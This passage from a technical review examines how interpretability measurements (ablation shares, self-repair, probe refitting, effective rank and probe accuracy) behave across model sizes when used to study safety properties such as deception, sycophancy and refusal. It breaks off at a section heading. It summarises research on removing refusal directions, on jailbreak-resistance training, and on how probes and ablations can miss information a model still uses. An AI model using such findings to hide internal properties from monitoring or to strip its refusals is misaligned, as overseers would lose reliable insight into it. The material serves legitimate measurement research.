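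McGrath and colleagues looked for this in a real model by measuring two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's most likely next token. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to that logit with everything else fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output.

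In a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the favored token, and they lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

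Self-repair by later layers can greatly reduce the share. Suppose a component adds 2 to the log-odds of a sycophantic answer, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. Without self-repair, ablating the component returns the probability to 50 percent, so the share is 43 percent with a floor of 0. If later layers restore 70 percent of the loss, the log-odds fall by only 0.6 and the probability is still 80 percent, so the share is 9 percent. Two models could therefore use a component to the same extent and have very different shares.

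*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

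"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated attention head, in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the rest of the vector. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 10, and the divisor before ablation is 2 percent larger than the divisor after it. The remaining 9.5 grows by 2 percent to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization alone makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct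 effect on average in many layers. Zero ablation can change the vector's length the most, and in one head of Pythia-160M it sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

Self-repair has been found in models of several sizes, but this does not show whether it gets stronger with size. Measuring a trend would require a single number for each model, which Rushing and Nanda caution is very hard to construct. For example, dividing self-repair by the direct effect often gives extreme values because the direct effect can be close to zero. If self-repair does get stronger with size, ablation will remove a smaller share of the behavior in larger models, even where the ablated mechanism matters just as much.

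Reporting the direct effect next to the share helps separate the two explanations. A component with a large direct effect and a small share probably has a backup. But the direct effect measures only what a component contributes straight to the output, so it misses components that work by passing information to later layers. Researchers can remove a direction at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, which prevents later layers from writing it back. Those layers can still carry the same information along other directions.

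### Whether ablation removes the information

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether ablating a probe's direction also removes information about the property the probe detects, by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still there, and the effect of the ablation does not show whether the model depends on it.

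Most of the experiments used networks with four layers and a width of 128. Jiang trained them to track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), how many brackets are still open, or the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects. The networks included transformers, older recurrent networks, and Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention.

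The new probes recovered almost all of the original accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 100 percent before and after the ablation. For Mamba on parity, it went from 98.7 to 98.8 percent. Of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, 58 stayed within 2 percentage points of their original accuracy.

The effect on the networks' own performance differed greatly between tasks. On brackets, removing one direction reduced the transformer's above-chance accuracy by close to a third. On parity and reorderings, the reduction was less than 5 percent for every network. Because the information survived in both cases, these results don't establish the usual interpretation, that the transformer needs the bracket count but the networks barely use parity.

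To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a preset limit. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions from the running model. Deleting many directions damages the model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions for comparison.

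The score was the ablation share with chance as the floor: the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy minus chance. On parity and reorderings, it rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. The networks had depended on this information, even though ablating a single direction made it look unimportant.

The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, averaged 0.46 and varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions left a new probe with 51 percent accuracy, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have stored parity at that layer in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

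Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models with a width of 768, after fine-tuning them on parity and brackets. Chance is 50 percent for parity and about 9 percent for brackets.

| Model and task | Share, probe directions removed | Share, random subspace removed | Accuracy of a new probe afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.024 | 54% |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.013 | 64% |
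| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.418 | 42% |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.103 | 49% |

The parity results are the clearest. In Mamba, removing a single direction eliminated only 0.02 percent of the accuracy, but that direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the small effect was uninformative about parity. Removing about 255 directions eliminated 89 percent of the accuracy.

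These figures are less suitable for comparing models. The ± values are standard deviations over four training runs and are larger than the gap between 0.71 and 0.89. The removal was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the shares as lower bounds on what would disappear under complete removal.

The lower bound holds only if the deleted directions carry nothing else that the model needs. Deleting a random subspace of the same dimension is an imperfect check on this, because that subspace may carry much less variance than the directions the probes find. In a model trained for one task, most of the activations' content probably serves that task. But a chat model uses its activations for many purposes, so deleting 256 directions could reduce capitulation by making the model incoherent.

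Aamir and Bin Adil's three categories for replies can help show whether an ablation has stopped a model from capitulating or merely broken it. If flips fall from 40 to 10 percent, the share that disappears is 75 percent with a floor of 0 in both cases. In the first case, holds rise by 30 percentage points. In the second, flips fall because most replies no longer commit to any answer.

Jiang's finding applies to directions taken from the weights of trained classifiers. Removing a difference of averages does more. With v as the difference and v̂ as its direction, the difference that remains after the ablation is

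v − (v · v̂)v̂ = v − ‖v‖v̂ = 0

The two groups now have the same average activation, so any weighted sum of coordinates also has the same average in both. A linear probe at that layer can therefore do little to separate the groups, at least on the examples that produced v. The averages may still differ on new examples or at other layers, and a nonlinear classifier could still tell the groups apart. Refitting a probe is therefore worthwhile for these directions too, and it takes little compute compared with the ablation.

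### How much to remove

Comparing models of different sizes requires a rule for how much to remove from each. The simplest rule is to remove one direction from each model, but a single direction may hold most of the mechanism in one model and a small part in another. The share then measures how concentrated the mechanism is. In Jiang's small networks, the share was below 5 percent when one direction was removed and above 78 percent when many were, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

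Removing more calls for a choice between a fixed number of components and a fixed fraction of them. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found show how much this choice can matter:

| Pythia model | Connections in the model | Fraction in the circuit | Approximate number in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| 160 million | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| 410 million | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
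| 1 billion | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| 1.4 billion | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter model, so it has far fewer connections in total. Its circuit has far fewer connections than the smaller model's circuit, but they make up a larger fraction of the model's total. Cutting a fixed 1,000 connections could remove this whole circuit but less than a third of the one in the 410-million-parameter model.

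The fractions don't cleanly measure the effect of model size either. Makou and colleagues set a separate pruning threshold for each model, and moving to the next threshold changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three. The circuits used to choose the thresholds also matched the full model less closely in the two largest models, which may explain part of the decline. Ablating the selected connections reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the rest. The share was therefore close to 1 at every model size, so an ablation this large cannot reveal a difference between models.

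A curve avoids having to choose a single cut. The researcher removes the most relevant directions one after another, plots the share against the number removed, and adds a second curve for random subspaces of the same dimension. Jiang plots results this way, and two points from the curves for small transformers show why the random subspaces matter:

| Transformer of width 128 | Directions removed | Share, probe directions | Share, random subspace |
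|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | about 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity | 32 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Parity | about 100 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The best number of directions to ablate differs between the bracket and parity tasks, even in networks of the same design and width. On brackets, ablating 100 directions instead of 32 raises the share of the behavior that disappears, but makes that share less informative, because ablating a random subspace of the same size does most of the same damage. Ablating 100 directions is the better test on parity.

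The two curves also show separately how much a model depends on the information and how widely it spreads that information, which a single share would combine. If one model needs 3 directions to reach a share of 50 percent and another needs 40, but both reach 90 percent well before random subspaces do any damage, they depend on the information to a similar extent, but the second spreads it more widely. If the second model's curve instead never rises above the random one, there is no evidence that it depends on the information at that layer.

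The choice of layer needs similar care. In one of Jiang's small Mamba networks, probes for the bracket count were perfect at two neighboring layers, but removing the probe's direction eliminated 12 to 14 percent of the accuracy at one and none at the other. The most sensitive layer was 64 percent of the way through Pythia-160M and 39 percent of the way through Pythia-410M. Removing one direction at these layers lowered accuracy by 30 and 21 percentage points, with standard deviations of 19 and 23 points, so Jiang sees no trend with model size. As with steering, researchers should choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the share on another.

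### The duplication test

In the duplicated model described earlier, a difference of averages has the direction (v̂, v̂)/√2. Removing it from an activation (h, h) gives

(h, h) − (h · v̂)(v̂, v̂) = (h′, h′)

where h′ is the original activation after the same ablation. The model loses exactly what it lost before, and the share is unchanged.

The share depends on how the researcher finds the direction. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). This destroys the model's performance if the model uses the first copy, but has no effect if it uses the second. A new probe can recover y in both cases. A method that favors probes with few nonzero weights could therefore give different shares for two versions of the same function. The difference of averages weights both coordinates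 equally, so removing that direction leaves (0, 0).

The test also shows why neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction of directions works for the whole experiment. For the directions that carry the property, the number removed should stay fixed. If a property occupies 5 directions in the original model, it still occupies 5 in the duplicated one, but removing the same fraction of the width would take out 10.

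Random subspaces, by contrast, have less effect as width grows, as random steering directions do. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of an activation's squared length, so removing 32 random directions takes away 25 percent of it at a width of 128, 3 percent at 1,024 and 0.4 percent at 8,192. Duplicating the coordinates doubles d, which halves the share that a random subspace removes if k is fixed. The gap between the two curves can therefore widen because of width alone.

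As with steering, the remedy is to build the control from differences between randomly paired activations. Both curves then stay the same under duplication when plotted against the number of directions. This control is also a stricter test than the random subspaces in Jiang's experiments.

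## Effective rank

An ablation curve shows how many directions a researcher has to remove before a behavior disappears. Effective rank also counts dimensions, but without intervening on the model. It depends only on how the model's activations vary across inputs, so it takes little compute at any model size. However, it cannot show whether the model uses the dimensions it counts.

### Soft rank and hard rank

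The calculation starts from the variances of the activations along their main directions. Dividing each variance by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The two most common counts are

soft rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

hard rank = 1 / Σ p²

Soft rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Hard rank, also called the participation ratio, is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares. If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, both ranks equal k. If the k shares are unequal, both ranks are less than k. For shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213, so the soft rank is 3.36. The squared shares add up to 0.344, so the hard rank is 2.91.

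Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, treat the two as members of one family, based on the Rényi entropies:

R_α = (Σ p^α)^(1/(1−α))

R_α is the hard rank at α = 2 and approaches the soft rank as α approaches 1. A higher α gives less weight to small shares, so R_α never rises as α increases. At α = 0, R_α is the number of dimensions with any variance, which is 4 in the example. As α goes to infinity, R_α approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is 2 in the example. For centered data (data with the mean subtracted), this limit is the stable rank.

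The members of the family can disagree about whether a larger model uses more dimensions. Suppose one dimension has 90 percent of the variance in two models, and the other 10 percent is spread evenly over 100 dimensions in the small model and over 1,000 in the large one:

| Count | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 2.19 | 2.76 |
| Hard rank | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.11 |
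| Dimensions needed for 95% of the variance | 51 | 501 |

The last row shows a fourth count that some safety researchers also call effective rank. It is the number of directions, taken from largest to smallest, whose shares must be added to reach a threshold. At a threshold of 90 percent, it would be 1 in both models.

Studies can also differ in whether they average before or after computing the effective rank. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) averages the spectra of many examples and three training runs, then computes one effective rank from the average. Computing a rank for each example and then averaging the ranks would generally give a different number. For instance, suppose one example has shares of 1 and 0 and another has shares of 1/2 and 1/2. Their soft ranks are 1 and 2, which average to 1.5, but the averaged shares of 3/4 and 1/4 have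 a soft rank of 1.75. A comparison of model sizes therefore has to use the same formula and the same order of averaging throughout.

### Dividing by width

Researchers sometimes divide the effective rank by the number of coordinates to compare layers of different sizes. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) does this for a model's weights rather than its activations, and calls the result proportional effective rank.

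The duplication test showed that writing every activation coordinate twice leaves the rank unchanged but halves the ratio of rank to width. For example, with four coordinates and shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the soft rank stays at 3.36, but its ratio to width falls from 0.84 to 0.42.

The absolute count is the better choice for measuring how many dimensions a model uses to represent deception, because the answer should not change when the model has spare coordinates. The fraction measures efficiency, and an engineer can use it to check whether a layer is wider than it needs to be. The duplicated model, for example, wastes half its width.

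### How the sample changes the count

Effective rank depends on the number of activations in the sample. With n centered activations, no measure of effective rank can exceed n − 1, and the hard rank underestimates the true value well before it nears that limit.

The reason is simple if the activations all have about the same length. In that case, 1 divided by the measured hard rank is the average squared cosine over all pairs of activations, including the pairs that match an activation with itself. For two different activations, the squared cosine averages 1/R, where R is the true hard rank. For an activation and itself it is 1, and these self-pairs make up a fraction 1/n of the total. So

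1/measured ≈ 1/R + 1/n

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general version. It adds a third term for experiments that record only some of the neurons, whereas researchers can record every coordinate in a language model.

The bias is largest for isotropic data, which vary equally in all d directions. The true hard rank is then d, and the measured one is about nd/(n + d). With 1,000 samples:

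| | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| True hard rank | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Measured hard rank | 506 | 891 |
| Measured hard rank divided by width | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Both models use all of their dimensions, so the true rank is eight times as high in the wider model, but the measured rank is less than twice as high. Dividing the measured rank by width makes the wider model seem to leave most of its dimensions unused.

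Real activations are far from isotropic, which reduces the bias. If the true hard rank is 50, 1,000 samples give about 48 at either width. The bias depends on the ratio of the true rank to the sample size, and width matters only if it raises the true rank. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that averages only over different examples, which removes most of the bias. In their tests on brain recordings and on a language model's activations, its value did not depend on the sample size.

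Noise, by contrast, raises the hard rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for a dataset in which each point is an average over several contexts and so has some estimation error. The error is about equally large in every direction, and its total grows with width. Suppose the true signal has variance 1 in each of 10 dimensions, and the error adds 0.01 in every dimension. With plenty of data points, the hard rank is about 40 for a width of 1,024 and about 767 for a width of 8,192, although the true value is 10 in both cases. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the rank from the variation the halves share.

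Effective rank also depends on which tokens are included. In the earlier example of a first token with norm 5,000 and 99 others with norm 100, pooling all the tokens would give the first one about 96 percent of the variance, and the hard rank would be about 1.1 regardless of what the other tokens represent.

### Feed-forward layers

The clearest evidence on width comes from models that differ in only one width. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. For each model size, they kept the width of the residual stream fixed and varied the width of the MLP's hidden layer across eight values, from one to eight times the residual stream's width. They measured the rank of the hidden activations just before the down-projection.

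They fitted a power law, rank ∝ D^β, to each set of results, where D is the width of the hidden layer. Doubling the width doubles the rank if β is 1, and raises it by about 41 percent if β is 0.5.

| Model | Exponent for soft rank | Exponent for hard rank |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130 million | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250 million | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

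Jha and Reagen conclude that widening the layer mostly adds dimensions with little variance, while the number of dominant dimensions stops growing early. In the example with 90 percent of the variance in one dimension, the soft rank likewise rises while the hard rank stays flat.

The soft rank clearly grows with width, but the evidence on the hard rank is weaker. All three confidence intervals for the hard rank's exponent include 1, so it could grow in proportion to width in any of the models. Two of the intervals also include 0, which would mean no growth. A power law fits the smallest model poorly because its hard rank stayed between 10 and 21 at the six narrowest widths, then jumped to 48 and 46 at the two widest. However, the order of the soft-rank and hard-rank exponents is the same in all three models.

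Dividing by width would have affected the soft and hard ranks of these models differently. In the smallest model, the soft rank was 22 percent of the width in the narrowest layer and 24 percent in the widest. The hard rank fell from 2.1 percent of the width in the narrowest layer to 1.1 percent in the widest.

The exponents also depend on where the network applies normalization. When Jha and Reagen placed it after each block instead of before, the soft-rank exponents of the two smaller models fell to 0.71 and 0.82. The largest model failed to train properly at greater widths, where its perplexity rose above 1,400, compared with 27 in the narrowest version. Nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions, so an extremely low rank can be a sign of failed training.

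### The same architecture with a different optimizer

An optimizer is the algorithm that uses error measurements to change the weights. In a 2026 study, Jha and Reagen trained one GPT-2-style architecture with several optimizers. They trained the main models on about 3 billion tokens of educational web text, again using eight hidden widths. These models had 160 million parameters at the standard width.

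AdamW, a widely used optimizer, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update about equally strong in all directions. Dion is similar but can restrict the update to a small fraction of the directions, here one-sixteenth.

| Optimizer and length of training | Exponent for soft rank | Exponent for hard rank |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 6,000 steps | 0.66 | 0.29 |
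| AdamW, 12,000 steps | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Dion, restricted updates, 6,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Muon, 6,000 steps | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Widening a layer hardly raises its hard rank with AdamW, but with Muon the hard rank grows almost in proportion to width. How well the models have learned doesn't fully explain this difference. The AdamW models needed 12,000 steps to predict text about as well as the Dion models did after 6,000, and by then the AdamW models' hard-rank exponent had fallen close to zero.

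The AdamW exponents are rough, because width explains only a third of the variation in hard rank after 6,000 steps and almost none after 12,000. The contrast with Muon is firmer for activations on rare tokens, where the exponents were 0.44 for AdamW and 1.02 for Muon. The contrast also appeared in models with 350 million parameters, where the exponents were 0.39 and 1.13, though these were based on only four widths. For the most common tokens in the smaller models, the exponents were 0.26 for AdamW and 0.59 for Muon, so the exponent depends on the input text as well as the optimizer.

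These results make trends in effective rank across published models hard to interpret. If a developer trained a small model with one optimizer and a large model with another, the change in optimizer could raise or lower the rank regardless of size. Training length also affects the rank, and it usually differs between models in the same family.

Both studies also measured the hidden layer, where the neuron rescaling described earlier changes the spectrum of a gated MLP. The models in the optimizer study use a squared ReLU with no gate, but their neurons can be rescaled in a similar way. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 multiplies its activation by 100, and dividing its output weights by 100 cancels this. Some of the difference between optimizers could therefore come from the scale of individual neurons. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the norm of its down-projection column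 before computing the rank would remove this effect, because the product stays the same when the neuron is rescaled.

### The residual stream follows the prompts

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured effective rank in 18 published models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions wide. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, at several depths.

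Guda split the residual stream into parts rather than computing one rank for all of it. He first removed the part of each activation that lies along the output weights of the token the model is about to predict. In what was left, he identified the leading part, which consists of the directions along which the prompts differ most. The number of directions equals the hard rank of that data. He then removed the leading part and a second, similar group of directions, and measured the rank of the remainder.

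One set of 224 prompts asked for short fixed answers, such as yes or no. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the hard rank of the leading part averaged about 4 on these prompts. It averaged about 14 on 96 story openings that the models had to continue freely. The same models were used in both cases, so the increase came from the prompts.

Width had no comparable effect. The table compares the smaller and larger model in four families:

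| Family | Parameters | Width | Leading part, story openings | Remainder, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 → 70 billion | 4,096 → 8,192 | 9.3 → 10.7 | 40.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen | 14 → 72 billion | 5,120 → 8,192 | 14.3 → 12.8 | 45.7 → 42.5 |
| Gemma | 9 → 27 billion | 3,584 → 4,608 | 9.3 → 5.9 | 34.0 → 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 → 120 billion | 2,880 → 2,880 | 17.5 → 17.4 | 48.2 → 64.7 |

The pairs are more informative than the correlation across all ten models. Guda reports a correlation of 0.27 between width and the rank of the leading part on the short-answer prompts, but with ten models the 95 percent interval is about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to rule out much. The remainder in the GPT-OSS models also rose by a third with no change in width.

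If the 224 prompts were independent, the sampling bias from using so few would be far too small to hide growth in rank proportional to width. The sampling formula would put Llama-8B's true rank at about 49, given its measured rank of 40. A model with twice that true rank would measure about 68, but Llama-70B measured 36.

But the prompts are not independent, because they are 14 questions, each in 16 wordings that combine four changes of style. If each question and each change of style simply added its own vector to the activation, the centered activations would span 13 + 4 = 17 dimensions in a model of any width. The measured remainder has a higher rank than that, so the activations also depend on the combinations. Even so, prompts that vary in so few ways are unlikely to reveal extra dimensions in a wide model. The experiment shows that these models use a similar number of dimensions to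 distinguish these prompts, but thousands of varied texts might reveal a difference.

Guda cites similar evidence from a 2023 study by Cheng and co-authors, who used a different measure based on the distances between neighboring activations. They found a dimension of around 10 in each of three OPT models, whose widths ranged from 1,024 to 4,096.

### Whether the studies conflict

Jha and Reagen widened the MLP's hidden layer, but not the residual stream, and found that the hidden layer's soft rank grows almost in proportion to its width. Guda found that the hard rank of the residual stream doesn't depend on width. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different activations.

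A high rank in the hidden layer does not necessarily carry over to the residual stream. In the 250-million-parameter model, the widest hidden layer had a soft rank of 1,777, but the residual stream has only 768 coordinates. The down-projection can pass on at most 768 independent directions, so more than half of the soft rank must be lost before the next layer.

The inputs and the models also differ. One group of studies used ordinary text and small models that the researchers trained for the purpose. The other used a few hundred designed prompts and large finished models, which differ from one another in data, depth and training method as well as width. Both findings could therefore be correct.

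However, at least one count of dimensions outside the MLP grows with width. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) trained Llama-style models with residual streams 512 to 3,072 wide, keeping the depth, data and training method fixed. It measured how activations align with backpropagated gradients, expressed as an effective number of dimensions. This number rose from 3 or 4 in the narrowest models to 9 or 10 in the widest. It is neither soft rank nor hard rank, so the increase does not contradict Guda's result, but it is a reason not to assume that width never matters. A direct test would compute a bias-corrected hard rank on the residual streams of models like these, using the same large body of text for each model.

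### The rank of all activations

The first difficulty for safety is that the activations contain everything the model represents, including the language, topic and grammar of the text, so a property such as deception may account for very little of the variance. Suppose the hard rank is 40 and a deception direction carries 0.1 percent of the variance. Deleting that direction lowers the hard rank to about 39.9, a much smaller change than choosing other prompts would cause. A model could therefore gain or lose the property with no visible change in the rank.

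A model's overall effective rank therefore doesn't indicate how safe the model is or how hard it is to monitor. Researchers first have to isolate the variation related to the safety property they are measuring.

### The rank of differences between safe and unsafe cases

A single difference of averages always has rank 1, so measuring effective rank requires many differences. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from OLMo-2-1B's activations on each of 60 harmful prompts. The stable rank of these differences was between about 1 and 3.

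Labunets did not center these differences, which makes a low value likely. Suppose the differences share an average vector of length 10, and the variation around it has a variance of 0.5 in each of 50 dimensions. Their average squared length is then 125, of which 100.5 lies along the shared vector. The uncentered stable rank is 125/100.5, or 1.24, while the centered one is 50. A low uncentered value means that one shared shift dominates, not that harmful prompts differ from one another in only a few ways.

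When the differences are rescaled to length 1, the stable rank gives nearly the same information as Braun's directional agreement, which is the average cosine between each difference and their mean. If that average is 0.7, at least 0.7² = 0.49 of the total squared length lies along the mean, so the stable rank cannot exceed about 2. Directional agreement is easier to interpret, and its chance level is known.

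The main question for safety is whether the rank has consequences, and in two experiments by Labunets, removing the refusal direction had less effect when the rank was higher. In the first, he selected harmful prompts that the model refused with few or many different opening words. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank. In the second, he fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the versions when each refused about 60 percent of the time. The rank was again higher with more openings.

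This is suggestive, but varied openings could change both the rank and the effect of ablation without the change in rank causing the change in effect. Other results from the same model are evidence against a tight link. The stable rank at each layer was about the same across the released checkpoints from successive stages of training, yet removing the refusal direction had much less effect after the first stage than after the later ones. All of these results come from one model with 1 billion parameters.

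Other studies count the dimensions of refusal and harmfulness differently and get different results. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless ones. Over-refusals needed substantially more directions to reach 80 percent of the variance. If the harmless requests covered more varied tasks, part of that gap would come from the prompts, as it did in Guda's experiment.

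*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for different kinds of harm and counted the directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variation among the probes' weights. One direction was enough at every layer except the second-to-last. When the paper removed the first probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, these again lay mostly along one direction. The low count therefore describes the probes that training happened to find, and other directions can hold more of the information, as with nullspace projection.

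A count of directions can also overstate the number of separate behaviors. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between proper refusals and over-refusals, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

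### The rank of the change made by safety training

A third approach compares a model before and after safety training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training in refusing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. At each layer they fitted a formula that predicts the new activation from the old one:

new activation ≈ W × old activation + b

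If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues computed the effective rank of W − I by counting the directions needed to account for a threshold share of the change.

Pan and colleagues trained one version of the model on examples of good replies and another with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In the first version, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 of 32 and returned to 1 at the end. In the second version, it kept rising until the last layer. They suggest that learning from pairs leads to more varied outputs. They also found that the largest direction predicted refusal in later layers, while some of the smaller ones responded to features of jailbreaks such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

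This rank comes closer to a safety property than the other two because it isolates what the training changed. However, the shares don't measure the size of the change, so a rank of 1 could describe a large change or a negligible one. Pan and colleagues interpret the rank of 1 in early layers as a sign that training added nothing new there, but showing that would also require the size of W − I. The calculation also leaves out b, so it misses any shift that training applies equally to every input. Their model had already been through safety training, so the rank describes an additional round of it.

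Neither Labunets nor Pan and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched directly for sets of directions that all control refusal. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support sets with more dimensions, which they tentatively attribute to greater width. Their count comes from interventions, so it concerns directions that affect behavior. Effective rank alone does not establish whether directions affect behavior.

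The link between effective rank and safety is unproven. These studies do not show that the rank of any of the three kinds of activation data predicts how often a model deceives, flatters or recognizes a test, or that a given rank means the same thing for safety in small and large models. To test for such a link, researchers would have to measure the rank of centered differences on the same prompts across a full range of model sizes, correct for sample size, and check whether the rank predicts how many directions they have to ablate in each model.

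## Probe accuracy and the baselines it needs

Effective rank covers everything the activations represent, whereas a probe tests for one chosen property, which is closer to what safety researchers want to know. But a linear probe has one weight per coordinate, so it is more flexible on a wider model. The same accuracy can therefore be strong evidence at one width and no evidence at another.

### Perfect separation by accident

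In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can perfectly separate points that have random labels. For N points in d dimensions with no accidental alignments, the share of all possible labelings that it can separate is

share = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)] / 2^(N−1)

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N−1. This is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

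Suppose a researcher records 2,000 activations and labels each one at random. If the activations are in general position, the chance that a linear probe with a bias term can separate the labels perfectly equals the chance that 1,999 fair coin tosses give no more heads than the model's width. The tosses give 999.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a width of 896, which is 4.6 standard deviations below that average, so the chance of perfect separation is about two in a million. Qwen2.5-14B has a width of 5,120, which is more than the number of tosses, so a probe can separate every labeling.

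| Width | Chance of separating 2,000 random labels |
|---|---|
| 896 | 0.0002% |
| 950 | 1.4% |
| 999 | 50% |
| 1,050 | 99% |
| 1,999 or more | 100% |

Accuracy on the training examples is therefore useless for comparing these two models. Even without perfect separation, the score at width 896 is inflated, because a probe fitted by least squares would label about 82 percent of the random training examples correctly.

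If the activations lie entirely within a smaller subspace, d is the dimension of that subspace. Unlike the effective rank, d counts a direction with very little variance in full, because the probe can give it a large weight.

### Held-out examples

This effect does not carry over to held-out examples. If the labels are random, no probe can predict new ones, so the expected accuracy is 50 percent at any width.

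Width can affect held-out accuracy in the opposite direction. Suppose the averages of two groups are two standard deviations apart along one direction, and the activations vary equally in every direction. The difference of averages then contains some noise from each coordinate, so a wider model gives a noisier probe. The expected AUROC on new examples is about:

| Training labels | Width 896 | Width 5,120 |
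|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Both models represent the property equally well, but with a limited number of labels the wider one seems worse.

In real models, probes can need fewer labels as the model gets larger. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes with between 32 and a million labels. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the probe for Qwen2.5-0.5B needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, while the probe for the 72-billion-parameter model needed about 240. The additional coordinates in the larger models evidently do not behave like pure noise.

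Their fitted formula shows how much a fixed number of labels can distort a comparison between models. With D labels, a probe has covered a fraction D/(D + D₀) of the distance from chance to its best score, where D₀ is the number of labels it needs to get halfway. At 1,000 labels, that fraction is 11 percent for the smallest model and 81 percent for the largest. The gap between their scores at 1,000 labels therefore depends on both the best score each probe could reach and how quickly it learns. Plotting the score against the number of labels separates these two effects.

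### What regularization and projection change

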